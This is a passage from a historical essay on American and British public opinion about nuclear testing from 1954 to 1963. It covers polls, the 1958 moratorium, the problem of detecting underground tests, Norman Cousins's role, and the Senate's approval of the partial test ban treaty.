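or 31 per cent, to hold both opinions by coincidence. The real overlap was no larger than that. People who worried about fallout were apparently no more likely than anyone else to want a treaty.

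Graham's explanation is that Americans saw fallout as a problem for the future. In April 1958 more people thought continued tests would threaten the health of later generations than thought they would not. In November 1961, just after a long series of Soviet tests, 61 per cent said there was not enough fallout in the air to be a danger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 52 per cent who saw a real danger in 1957 were also asked about current tests. The 1961 question was about the amount of fallout already in the air, which many people may have found easier to dismiss.

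Two other explanations are Americans' distrust of the Soviet Union and their faith in technology. In July 1957, 60 per cent of Gallup's sample thought the development of peaceful nuclear power was a good argument for continuing the tests, and 49 per cent were impressed by the promise of bombs with less fallout. Gallup introduced both arguments as the view of "some authorities", which must have made them harder to reject.

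### How much did people care?

Polls differ widely on the salience of nuclear testing, meaning how much it mattered to people compared with other issues. In all seven polls that asked people to name an issue themselves, between 1 and 5 per cent named testing. When Gallup asked for the most important problem facing the country, 1 per cent named testing in February, April and July 1959, and 3 per cent did in September. In December 1961, shortly after the Soviet and American governments had resumed testing, 3 per cent of Minnesotans named it as the problem Congress should deal with first.

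When interviewers raised the subject, the average was 34 per cent. Graham does not claim that either figure is the correct one. An open question makes people choose one problem out of all those on their minds, while a closed question lets them express interest in testing without choosing it over other problems.

The average also conceals large differences between the closed questions:

- In November 1956, 17 per cent of Minnesotans said that hydrogen bomb tests were a major election issue for them personally.
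- In January 1955, 23 per cent of a national sample had talked with friends about atomic or hydrogen bombs in the past week or so.
- In March 1955, 46 per cent took "a great deal of interest" in the hydrogen bomb tests, more than in the crisis over Formosa (now Taiwan), at 36 per cent, or in the United Nations, at 20 per cent.
- In April 1957, 60 per cent said they would be very interested in a news story about how atomic bombs affect people, including whether the tests harmed their own health. New ways of treating disease scored 70 per cent and the causes of economic depressions 63.

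Reading a newspaper story takes little commitment, so the last figure is bound to be high. The question about the election is a better guide to votes, and it produced the lowest figure. Open questions can also produce high figures. Smith (2003) notes that Americans seldom named Cuba as a top concern before the autumn of 1962. In two polls at the end of that year, after the missile crisis, 59 and 43 per cent named either Cuba or the threat of war. Testing never came close to those levels. Most people had heard of the tests and many were curious about them, but few put them ahead of war, illness or the cost of living.

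Views differed less between groups than one might expect. Graham found sharp divisions between Republicans and Democrats only around the 1956 election, when the candidates took opposite sides. Women were only slightly more critical of testing than men, although Women Strike for Peace relied heavily on the concerns of mothers. Young adults were usually more critical than their elders until 1962. People on the Pacific coast were the most critical, and people in the Rocky Mountain states were the most enthusiastic, although fallout from the Nevada tests often passed over them.

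### Did opinion swing from year to year?

Graham found that public opinion on nuclear tests was steadier than Eugene Rosi had concluded from his studies of test-ban polls in the 1960s. When Graham plotted every poll on one graph, he saw the same wild swings as Rosi, but most of them disappeared once he separated questions about continued testing from questions about an agreement. Rosi had noticed that people answered differently about halting American tests and about signing an agreement, but he still considered opinion volatile. His conclusion fitted a common belief among political scientists after the Second World War that the public was moody about foreign affairs and that governments could not safely rely on its views. Most later accounts of the treaty drew on Rosi's work, which Graham criticizes for using only polls from 1954 to 1958.

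He measures the remaining variation by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical poll lies from the average. Without a few polls that asked unusual questions, it was 12.6 points around an average of 63 per cent for continued testing, and 10.7 points around an average of 73 per cent for a mutual ban.

Graham is right that Rosi's swings came largely from mixing the two questions, but "stable" overstates how consistent the remaining polls are. The polls on continued testing have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so about a third would normally fall below 50 per cent or above 76. The polls he left out include the Minnesota poll of March 1960, which found a majority against new tests. That omission is hard to justify, because public opinion during the moratorium is part of what is in dispute.

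Much of the remaining change in opinion followed government policy. People backed tests while the United States was testing, Minnesotans opposed new ones once it had stopped, and nearly all of them approved when it started again. This may be because they trusted the president. Graham's best evidence against this is that polls in the first seven months of 1961 already showed a majority for new tests, while Kennedy was still keeping to the moratorium. But the pollsters reminded people that there was still no treaty, so some of the change may have come from the wording of the question.

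His case is stronger on the mutual ban. Support was about 65 per cent in early 1955, two years before SANE existed, and 61 per cent in 1963, by the Coalition's figure. Most Americans already favoured a mutual ban, so campaigners did not have to win them over.

### Did educated Americans follow the government?

Graham argues that the attentive public, the well-informed minority who follow an issue closely, lagged behind the general public on the test ban. Scholars used to assume that new opinions on foreign policy started with this minority and then spread to everyone else. In 1955 and 1956, people with a college education supported testing more than the general public did, and supported a mutual ban less. After President Eisenhower began speaking in favour of a ban in 1957, they came to support one more than everyone else did. Graham concludes that they were following the government.

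The first of three difficulties with this is the small number of graduates polled. Fewer than one American in ten had a college degree, so a typical sample of 1,500 would have included fewer than 150 graduates, and a percentage based on so few people can easily be wrong by 8 points in either direction. Some of the gaps Graham found in opinion on continued testing were 15 points or more, too large to be chance, but smaller gaps could be.

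The timing of the polls is a bigger problem. Graham breaks down opinion on a mutual ban by education in only five polls, from March 1955, early 1956, April 1957, January 1958 and the summer of 1963. Between early 1956 and January 1958, the National Academy of Sciences reported on fallout, Stevenson campaigned for a halt to hydrogen bomb tests, Pauling collected his first thousands of signatures and SANE published its first advertisement. Educated people read more newspapers than others and would have noticed these events as well as Eisenhower's change of policy. The polls cannot show which of them changed educated people's opinions.

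The leading newspaper columnists supported Eisenhower's refusal to negotiate in 1956 and 1957 and were divided by 1958, as Graham's account would predict. But in April 1958, days after the Soviet Union stopped testing, American editors blamed their own government for letting Moscow take a "devastating propaganda lead", according to *Press Views On A-Test Ban*, a news report from New York in a New Zealand paper. The editors were ahead of the administration, which did not offer to suspend its own tests until August, but they complained more about lost prestige than about fallout.

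The polls do support the narrower claim that educated Americans as a group did not lead the country towards a test ban. Those who campaigned for one were a small and untypical group of educated people.

### British opinion on disarming alone

British pollsters asked a different question, because CND wanted Britain to give up its own bomb. Rai's *Bruce's Tribe* lists the main poll results, taken from a 1989 study by the political scientist Hugh Berrington.

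| Date | Poll | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1954 | Gallup | We should not use atomic weapons in any circumstance | 24% |
| April 1960 | Gallup | Give up nuclear weapons entirely | 20% |
| May 1963 | Gallup | Give up nuclear weapons entirely | 23% |
| July 1963 | National Opinion Polls | Give up the independent nuclear deterrent | 24% |
| August 1963 | Butler and Stokes | Have nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances | 15% |
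| July 1964 | National Opinion Polls | Give up the independent nuclear deterrent | 16% |

Rai, a peace campaigner, claims that at least a fifth of the British have always been unilateralists, but two of these six polls show less than that. The first poll, from 1954, may not measure unilateralism, since a person can oppose ever using the bomb and still want to keep it to deter an enemy. Peace News, the pacifist paper that printed his chart, explains that he counted the 1954 answer as support for unilateralism because later polls gave similar figures.

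The July and August 1963 results differ by nine points, most likely because the questions were worded differently. Britain could have given up its independent deterrent and stayed under American protection, but having nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances would have meant giving up that protection too, as CND's policy of leaving NATO implied. Support for CND's full policy was therefore probably nearer 15 per cent than 24.

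These figures do not reflect CND's growth. Another Gallup poll, taken in April 1958, the month of the first Aldermaston march, found that 25 per cent approved of Britain giving up its hydrogen bomb without waiting for other countries. Two years later, when the marches were far bigger, 20 per cent wanted to give up nuclear weapons entirely, as did 23 per cent in 1963. The questions differed, but none of the results suggests that the marches converted many people. Labour voters were more likely than Conservatives to oppose the British bomb, but when the unilateralists won the vote at Labour's 1960 conference, about a fifth of the public agreed with them.

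British poll answers also depended on whether the question mentioned Soviet nuclear weapons. The clearest example is from 1985, when CND publicised a Gallup poll in which 46 per cent opposed a defence policy that relied on the possible use of nuclear weapons. Lewis (1985), an opponent of CND, then paid Gallup to ask whether Britain should keep its nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them. Sixty-eight per cent said yes and 26 per cent said no. Both wordings favoured the side that used them, but Lewis was right that the difference between 46 and 26 per cent did not come from a change in public opinion.

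### How Washington followed opinion abroad

The United States Information Agency, which Eisenhower set up in 1953 to promote American policy abroad, also studied foreign opinion. Its research reports covered German public opinion, among other subjects, according to LexisNexis' *Records of the USIA Part 1* (2021), a guide to the agency's papers. International Research Associates, a commercial firm in New York, asked about atomic weapons testing in its international "World-Poll" surveys of 1957 and 1958, according to the catalogue entry for Churchill Archives Centre's *International Opinion Polling, 1957* (2017).

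Officials who needed a quick answer relied on newspapers, broadcasts and protests. In February 1955 they wanted to know how people abroad had reacted to the Atomic Energy Commission's reassuring report on fallout. The task fell to the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated Eisenhower's foreign policy. Its *Preliminary Report on Overseas Reaction to the AEC Report*, written within days, found widespread press interest only in Japan. In Western Europe, only the British press gave the report much coverage, and even there Britain's decision to build a hydrogen bomb overshadowed it. Officials could see from this that editors had other stories to print that week, but not how many of their readers were worried about fallout.

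The method worked better for judging reactions to a single event. When the Soviet Union announced in 1961 that it would test again, the agency's director, Edward R. Murrow, sent President Kennedy a summary of reactions around the world. In the *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, he reported that some commentators in non-aligned countries had criticised Moscow and added that an American return to testing would also be "a very bad thing". He thought the United States would benefit from waiting. Kennedy resumed testing two weeks later.

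After the United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, a State Department report to the White House, described the Japanese reaction as "relatively restrained" and gave some of the credit to American diplomacy and a speech by the president. The evidence included demonstrations outside the American embassy, formal protests by the Japanese government, and newspapers that were now also criticising the Soviet Union. This evidence could not show whether the millions of Japanese who had signed the petition against nuclear weapons had changed their minds.

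## Did public pressure stop nuclear tests in 1958?

Foreign opinion, which American officials followed through newspapers, broadcasts and protests, did more than domestic opinion to bring about the test moratorium of 1958. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, acknowledged this in private. They worried about losing allies and seldom mentioned marchers. But they had also worried about America's image in 1954 and did not stop testing then, so something else must also have changed by 1958.

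### Publicity instead of a test ban

In February 1954, before the Bravo test, Eisenhower rejected a proposal by Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, for a moratorium on testing the largest bombs. In April, after Bravo and Nehru's call for a standstill, Dulles revived the idea. According to the *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a secret government document, he suggested exploring an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and Eisenhower asked Lewis Strauss and Admiral Radford, the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to study the proposal.

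Eisenhower liked the idea of a moratorium for its effect abroad. Burr and Montford quote what he told the National Security Council, his senior advisers on foreign and defence policy, that May: "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He thought a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. But Strauss and the Defense Department wanted to go on testing, and in June, after officials finished their study, Eisenhower decided against a ban.

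Eisenhower offered publicity and studies instead of limiting nuclear tests, according to *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989). His administration showed a half-hour film of the first hydrogen bomb test on prime-time television, and he announced that the United States would not build bigger bombs. In 1955 he gave Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, cabinet rank as his disarmament adviser. He also agreed to studies of fallout by the National Academy of Sciences and the United Nations, and proposed "Open Skies", a plan for the superpowers to inspect each other from the air. Graham attributes most of these measures to public pressure.

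In February 1955, just before the Atomic Energy Commission published its reassuring report on fallout, Strauss told the National Security Council that he had cut the references to genetics because they showed how little the government knew about the subject, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

Late that year the Soviet Union proposed that both sides stop testing. The United States replied that a test ban would have to come with a "cut-off", an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. Since the Americans already had a far larger stock of both, few scholars think the offer was serious.

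### Stevenson's proposal

In April 1956 Adlai Stevenson, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, told a meeting of newspaper editors that the United States should stop testing its largest hydrogen bombs. He won the nomination and raised the subject again in the autumn. According to Graham, he either called outright for an American halt or failed to explain that the Soviet Union would have to stop too.

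Eisenhower had seen confidential State Department polls on stopping nuclear tests. He attacked Stevenson's proposal as one-sided and insisted on strict inspection. Stevenson neither denied that the proposal was one-sided nor answered the demand for inspection. Most Americans would have backed a mutual ban, but not the halt by the United States alone that Stevenson had proposed. He had reason to think the proposal was going over well, because crowds responded warmly and most of the people who wrote to him agreed, but these were mainly people who already cared about fallout.

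Events in the last weeks of the 1956 campaign further weakened Stevenson's position. Soviet leaders publicly repeated their own offer to stop testing at once, and then Soviet troops invaded Hungary while Britain and France attacked Egypt. Eisenhower won 41 of the 48 states.

Most political reporters thought the issue had cost Stevenson more votes than it won him. They were probably right, but nobody can say how many votes. Eisenhower was also a popular president who had already beaten him once. The main academic survey of the election had no question about nuclear tests. Graham thinks the proposal mostly confirmed the choice of people already leaning towards Eisenhower.

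He also blames Stevenson for setting back a test ban, because the campaign undercut officials who had been working on a mutual agreement that September. Eisenhower was publicly attacking an idea close to one Dulles had raised with him privately two years earlier. The secret *Chronology*, which lists the moratorium proposals his administration had considered, is dated 21 October, about two weeks before the vote.

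### What changed in 1957 and 1958

After the election Eisenhower moved towards negotiation, though his advisers still held him back. In May 1957 he authorised Stassen to seek European support for a temporary halt to testing, but the attempt failed and ended Stassen's influence. The next month Eisenhower leaned towards accepting a Soviet proposal for a halt of two or three years. Scientists from the weapons programme talked him out of it, arguing that they needed more tests to develop "clean" bombs with little fallout.

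Their influence on him weakened over the following year. In September 1957 the commission set off a 1.7-kiloton explosion, code-named Rainier, inside a mountain in Nevada. It showed that weapons designers could test underground, so giving up tests in the open air would hinder them less than they had feared in 1954.

The shock of Sputnik that October led Eisenhower to appoint James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and to create the President's Science Advisory Committee. He could now get technical advice from people outside the Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March 1958 that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. It also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could catch most cheating, except for small underground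 tests. Strauss left the commission that summer, and his successor, John McCone, had less influence with the president.

In late March American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to announce a halt to testing within days. Dulles telephoned Eisenhower and urged him to announce an American halt first, because otherwise "we would be aping them", according to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles*. At a White House meeting the next day, he argued that good world opinion was vital in the long run. Strauss, the deputy defence secretary Donald Quarles and General Nathan Twining, who had succeeded Radford, objected, and Twining thought the allies might conclude that the Americans had become frightened. Dulles recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* that "in the end we let the proposal drop." His draft announcement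 repeated the official line that fallout from tests was insignificant, so he was not proposing a halt for health reasons.

The Soviet Union announced its halt on 31 March. In his reply to Khrushchev, Eisenhower pointed out that Moscow had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. But he also offered to begin technical work on how to monitor a ban, and this offer led to the Geneva conference.

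Dulles put his case more bluntly on 26 April to a group of outside advisers. According to *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958), he warned that without some gesture towards disarmament the country might over the next few years "lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom", and asked whether better bombs were worth "moral isolation". Strauss doubted that a halt would win much goodwill. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, predicted, largely correctly, that the two sides would simply argue about inspection and that the world would think the Americans were putting up obstacles.

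### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to work out whether anyone could secretly break a test ban. James Fisk, a member of the president's science committee, led the American delegation. An explosion in the open air produces radioactive debris, a burst of radio noise and a pressure wave that travels through the atmosphere, but a deep underground explosion may produce only a tremor.

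The experts' main method for identifying such a tremor was to look at its first movement. A buried explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave to reach any instrument is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, pushing the ground ahead of them and pulling the ground behind. Some instruments therefore record a push first and others a pull. If any instrument clearly records a pull first, the tremor was not a bomb.

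The method needs instruments on many sides of the event, since a few stations might all lie where an earthquake pushes the ground outward. It also needs a strong signal, because the first movement is often the faintest part of the record and in a small tremor cannot be distinguished from the background shaking caused by wind, waves and traffic. In doubtful cases, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for signs of digging or radioactivity.

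The experts considered two networks:

- A network of about 650 stations would detect and identify explosions down to 1 kiloton.
- A network of about 170 would do so down to 5 kilotons with 90 per cent reliability, and would have some capacity below that.

Their August report recommended the smaller one. It left diplomats to settle the awkward questions of who would staff the stations and who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

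There was little evidence behind these figures. McCone pointed out at a meeting in early August that the experts were designing a worldwide system from the results of Rainier, the only underground nuclear explosion so far.

### The decision of August 1958

Eisenhower had expected since at least July to stop testing. Joseph Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that the two men discussed "growing pressure" from foreign relations. Eisenhower said he would tell the commission to add any tests it really needed to the current series.

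Public pressure also worried opponents of a halt. Edward Teller and the commission's Willard Libby sent McCone's office a plan that they hoped would keep public opinion from forcing the country to stop testing completely. Under the plan, each superpower could either limit the fallout it released each year or test only underground. A staff paper enclosed with *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant* rejected this as a retreat from earlier American proposals. The staff argued that the plan would do nothing to stop other countries from developing bombs and would let Moscow avoid inspection. The underground option was close to the bargain that the superpowers made in 1963.

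At the meeting in early August, Dulles told the defence officials that he recommended a halt with regret. He said the United States had a strong case for testing, but few countries would stand with it. As long as the country could retaliate, he said, being "isolated, encircled and strangled" was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack. Quarles accepted the halt for a slightly different reason. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he thought that by going to Geneva the government had implicitly committed itself to a halt if the experts could agree on inspection.

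On 20 August Eisenhower told Strauss that the Atomic Energy Commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. Two days later Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. A week later he approved extra explosions in Nevada, which McCone had requested in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1958). The British agreed to stop after the United States promised them help with weapons design.

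Dulles's private remarks to Quarles and McCone are better evidence of the importance of opinion than any speech, because he had no public to please. He may still have exaggerated the danger of losing allies, since he had sceptical colleagues to persuade and military men would take that argument seriously. When he spoke of opinion, he was thinking of governments in Tokyo, London and Bonn that faced hostile voters and might lose office. The Japanese petitions and the British marches had helped to create that hostility, so campaigners abroad can plausibly claim some indirect credit, although Dulles did not mention them or their campaigns in these conversations.

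It is harder to credit American campaigners with the halt. Most Americans in the spring of 1958 wanted that year's tests to go ahead, and Graham concludes that if Eisenhower stopped testing in the name of public opinion, he had misread it. That judgment is a little unfair, since his offer to stop depended on the Soviet Union stopping too, and the administration's polls had shown support for a mutual ban. But the halt began without a treaty or an inspection system.

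In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* (2006), the historian Benjamin Greene argues that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban throughout but depended on his technical advisers, and that Strauss and Teller obstructed him until Killian's committee offered different advice. His account explains the timing better than foreign opinion does. In 1954 Eisenhower had complained about looking like a warmonger but done nothing, and the advice he received is one of the main things that changed between then and 1958.

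Still, the new advisers did not claim that science settled the matter. When the State Department asked Killian that August to choose between its plan and the commission's, he answered that it depended on whether the government wanted to ease tensions or to go on developing weapons. The scientists had removed the main military objection to a halt, but Dulles still wanted one because of opinion abroad, and the Soviet announcement made that concern urgent.

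### Why the experts' network soon looked inadequate

The extra Nevada tests that autumn included several underground, and their results contradicted the Geneva experts' calculations. The air force office that monitored foreign explosions concluded that a bomb of a given size was harder to distinguish from an earthquake than the experts had thought, and that many more earthquakes produced tremors of the same strength. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so even slightly overestimating the strength of a bomb's signal means greatly undercounting the earthquakes that could be mistaken for one.

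American negotiators gave the Soviet delegation the news in January 1959. The Soviets called it a diversion and refused to reopen the experts' report. On 12 January Dulles told Eisenhower that the Soviets would see the American change of position as a breach of faith.

Theorists soon added a second problem. If a bomb goes off in the middle of a very large cavity, the pressure has dropped by the time it reaches the walls, and the rock carries away a much weaker wave. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, calculated that such a hole could reduce the signal by a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton explosion would then look like one of

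100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 kilotons.

In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, told Eisenhower that about 1,715 Soviet earthquakes a year were at least that strong. He said inspectors would have almost no chance of catching a series of small tests unless they visited all of them. Eisenhower concluded that underground testing seemed impossible to control.

The air force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, as Soviet scientists argued at the time, and secrecy delayed the correction for years, according to Burr and Montford. Graham calls Bethe's study flawed and says that later work by RAND and Teller's laboratory refuted it, but on the number of earthquakes the 1958 experts were closer to the truth than their critics. The objection that tests could be hidden in a big hole was sounder in theory, but hiding even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of about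 a million cubic metres, or a sphere some 125 metres across. Robert Bacher, the physicist who reviewed the idea for the government, doubted that it was practical.

### The end of the moratorium

The new doubts helped opponents of the moratorium, and McCone proposed banning only atmospheric tests. Dulles answered in January 1959 that he had to stick to a comprehensive ban even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept it. Otherwise, he said, the United States would get all the blame when the talks failed. Eisenhower offered an atmospheric ban in April anyway, and Khrushchev rejected it.

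Foreign opinion probably did more to prolong the moratorium than to start it. By the end of 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, and former president Truman were calling for new underground tests. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission also wanted to resume, and Eisenhower no longer believed that anyone could detect small underground tests. He announced that the moratorium would expire on 31 December and that the country would then be free to test, but he promised to give notice first. With a summit and a presidential visit to Russia coming up, his officials thought that resuming would be too damaging, and he held back.

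The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to a treaty in early 1960. The Americans proposed banning every test except underground explosions too weak to identify, roughly those below 20 kilotons, and the Soviet Union accepted on condition that both sides also suspended those smaller tests for a time. Eisenhower agreed in principle, but the May summit that was to settle the details collapsed over the U-2 affair. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted about twenty.

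Kennedy inherited the moratorium in January 1961, along with Eisenhower's advice to end it. Polls in the first half of that year showed majorities of Americans in favor of new tests. A scientific panel told Kennedy there was no urgent need for them, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed, and a crisis was growing over West Berlin. By early August he had decided that the United States should resume testing fairly soon, and he was mainly concerned about how this would look at the United Nations.

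Khrushchev was under pressure from his own military and resumed testing first, on 1 September. The Soviet Union set off about 50 atmospheric explosions in 60 days. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the United States resumed underground testing on 15 September.

Americans took longer to accept new tests in the open air. In November 1961 Gallup found more opponents than supporters, but supporters were ahead by January 1962 and a clear majority by March. Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing in April.

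## Why was a test ban treaty signed in 1963, and why was it only partial?

In August 1962, while American nuclear tests were again under way over the Pacific, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. One would have banned every nuclear test and sent inspectors into the Soviet Union to check suspicious tremors. The other would have banned all but underground tests and needed no inspectors. Khrushchev turned both down, but eleven months later he accepted the limited version with small changes.

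The Cuban missile crisis came between the two decisions. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and both governments were close to war for almost two weeks. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that they might now "make real progress", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of State Department records.

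### Three inspections or eight

Kennedy and Khrushchev still wanted a comprehensive ban, and the dispute over inspections had narrowed to a difference of a few visits a year. The Americans had first asked for 20, enough to sample a fifth of the Soviet tremors that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. By late 1962 they thought eight to ten visits would deter cheating, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union, which had withdrawn its offer of three in late 1961, now offered two or three.

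A rough sum shows what was at stake. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among 100 tremors and the inspectors chose three sites at random. The chance that they would miss every test is

95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 ≈ 0.86,

so they would catch the cheating about 14 per cent of the time. Eight visits would raise the figure to 35 per cent and twenty to 68. Real inspectors would have done better, because intelligence reports would have pointed them towards likely sites, and there were fewer Soviet earthquakes than the Americans believed. Still, even the American figure relied on Moscow being unwilling to take a moderate risk of exposure.

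Khrushchev cared less about the odds than about foreign inspectors travelling around his country. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

A misunderstanding made matters worse. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had twice talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets took him to mean that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas with few earthquakes, and his aide confirmed this. The mention of "two" may have caused the confusion. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he thought was an American offer, and Kennedy had to tell him that it was not one.

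### Norman Cousins in Moscow

According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, an article on Norman Cousins's part in the treaty, Khrushchev had already persuaded the other Soviet leaders to accept two or three inspections, and he felt betrayed. Cousins, the magazine editor who had helped found SANE, had visited Khrushchev only days before the December letter. Pope John XXIII had asked him to go, hoping to improve relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Before leaving, Cousins offered to carry a message for Kennedy, who asked him to convince Khrushchev that the United States wanted peaceful relations and a test ban.

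Cousins and Khrushchev talked alone for more than three hours. Khrushchev said he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway", and five days later he sent the letter on inspections. Cousins may have encouraged him, but Khrushchev also believed that Dean had already offered him acceptable terms.

Kennedy asked Cousins to go again in the spring, when the talks were stuck. In April Cousins spent six hours at Khrushchev's country retreat trying to persuade him that nobody had meant to trick him. Khrushchev finally accepted that it had been "an honest misunderstanding" but said Kennedy had to make the next move. Wittner takes most of this from Cousins's memoir, so it probably shows Cousins at his most persuasive. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, also thought the April visit important. But it did not settle the number of inspections, and by July Khrushchev was refusing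 to allow any.

Cousins had more effect in Washington. He urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and on 1 June he sent in a 16-page draft. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, used some of its language in the speech. The historian Peter Kuznick writes in American University's *Norman Cousins* that the White House wrote the speech without consulting the State Department, the CIA or the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, later said the State Department would never have proposed it.

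In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Cold War and warned them against "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". He also announced that the United States had stopped testing in the atmosphere and that senior American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

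*Peacemaker in the Cold War* (Pietrobon, 2025), a dissertation on Cousins, treats him as a pioneer of what diplomats now call Track II diplomacy, in which private citizens try to influence how governments deal with each other. His reputation as a critic of both sides' tests helped him in that role, but he had access to Khrushchev because the Pope and the president had asked him to go, so few other campaigners could have done the same.

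### Ten days in July

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, the under secretary of state, to Moscow with instructions to seek the widest ban he could get and to settle for a limited one. Khrushchev ended any hope of a comprehensive ban on the first day, 15 July, by ruling out inspections. Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the British representative, then turned to their governments' August 1962 draft of a limited ban.

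The Soviets objected to two clauses in the draft. One allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, if the signatories agreed, and the other let a country withdraw if another country's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions, and the Soviets accepted the right to withdraw. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact but did not insist on it. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers, Dean Rusk, Lord Home and Andrei Gromyko, signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Kennedy sent several senators with Rusk so that they would have a stake in the result.

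### Persuading the generals and the Senate

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator voted. Kennedy was most worried about the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who had argued in April that the United States could stay ahead only by testing "in all environments". On 9 July he told their chairman that they could say what they liked to Congress later, but he did not want them to meet and take a formal position while Harriman was in Moscow, because it would leak (secret tape quoted in John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban*, 2007).

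The Chiefs gave the treaty conditional support in August. The administration promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better equipment for detecting foreign explosions. Rusk and Harriman also assured them that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. These promises, usually known as the safeguards, made it hard for senators to argue that the treaty would weaken the country, and they committed Kennedy to more testing underground.

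Cousins, meanwhile, ran the public campaign. He had begun bringing together about 30 sympathetic groups in October 1962, and in the summer of 1963 he directed the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Kennedy helped set up. Kennedy met its members on 7 August to thank them and hear about their advertising plans. Cousins also debated Edward Teller on television several times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Test Ban Special* (1963) asked members to visit and write to their senators, and to get others to write too.

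Letters mattered to Congress, at least in principle. When students marched in Washington in February 1962, congressional aides told The Harvard Crimson that mail heavily favoured new tests and that the marchers would gain influence if they could change that. In the 1963 treaty debate, letters from opponents peaked late. Most of the senators and assistants interviewed the next spring thought someone had organised these letters, and had ignored them.

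On 8 July, a week before the Moscow talks, Harris (1963) reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* that 47 per cent of Americans approved of a test ban agreement without conditions and another 26 per cent with conditions. Most of the second group wanted inspections or proof that the Russians would keep their word. Seventeen per cent were opposed and 10 per cent were unsure. Only 10 per cent gave less fallout as their main reason, while 16 per cent simply wanted to find a way to end the tests. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the article as a leaflet.

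Gallup's result in August looks similar but covers fewer people. Of the 77 per cent who had heard of the treaty, 63 per cent wanted the Senate to approve it and 17 per cent did not. As a share of the whole public, that is

0.77 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49,

or about half in favour, with 13 per cent against. The rest had no opinion or had not heard of the treaty. A University of Michigan survey found that 47 per cent of women were in that position, compared with 22 per cent of men, in spite of two years of campaigning by Women Strike for Peace.

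The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1. Six of the seven members of a military subcommittee warned in a report of "serious, and perhaps formidable" disadvantages, according to Time's *The Congress*. Barry Goldwater, soon to be the Republican presidential candidate, proposed making the treaty depend on Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, but the Senate rejected this by 75 votes to 17. On 24 September it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

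Graham thinks the polls decided the outcome. Twenty-three senators regularly voted against Kennedy on related questions, and about a dozen more votes could have defeated the treaty. Once the polls showed how popular it was, he argues, the doubters had nothing to gain from a fight. But officials were already predicting between 80 and 83 votes for the treaty before it was signed and before the Citizens Committee's main advertising, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*, a news report from 29 July. Officials have reasons to sound confident, but their forecast was almost exactly right. The campaign probably did not create the support for the treaty, though it may have stopped it from slipping.

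### Fear, fallout, China and a cheap bargain

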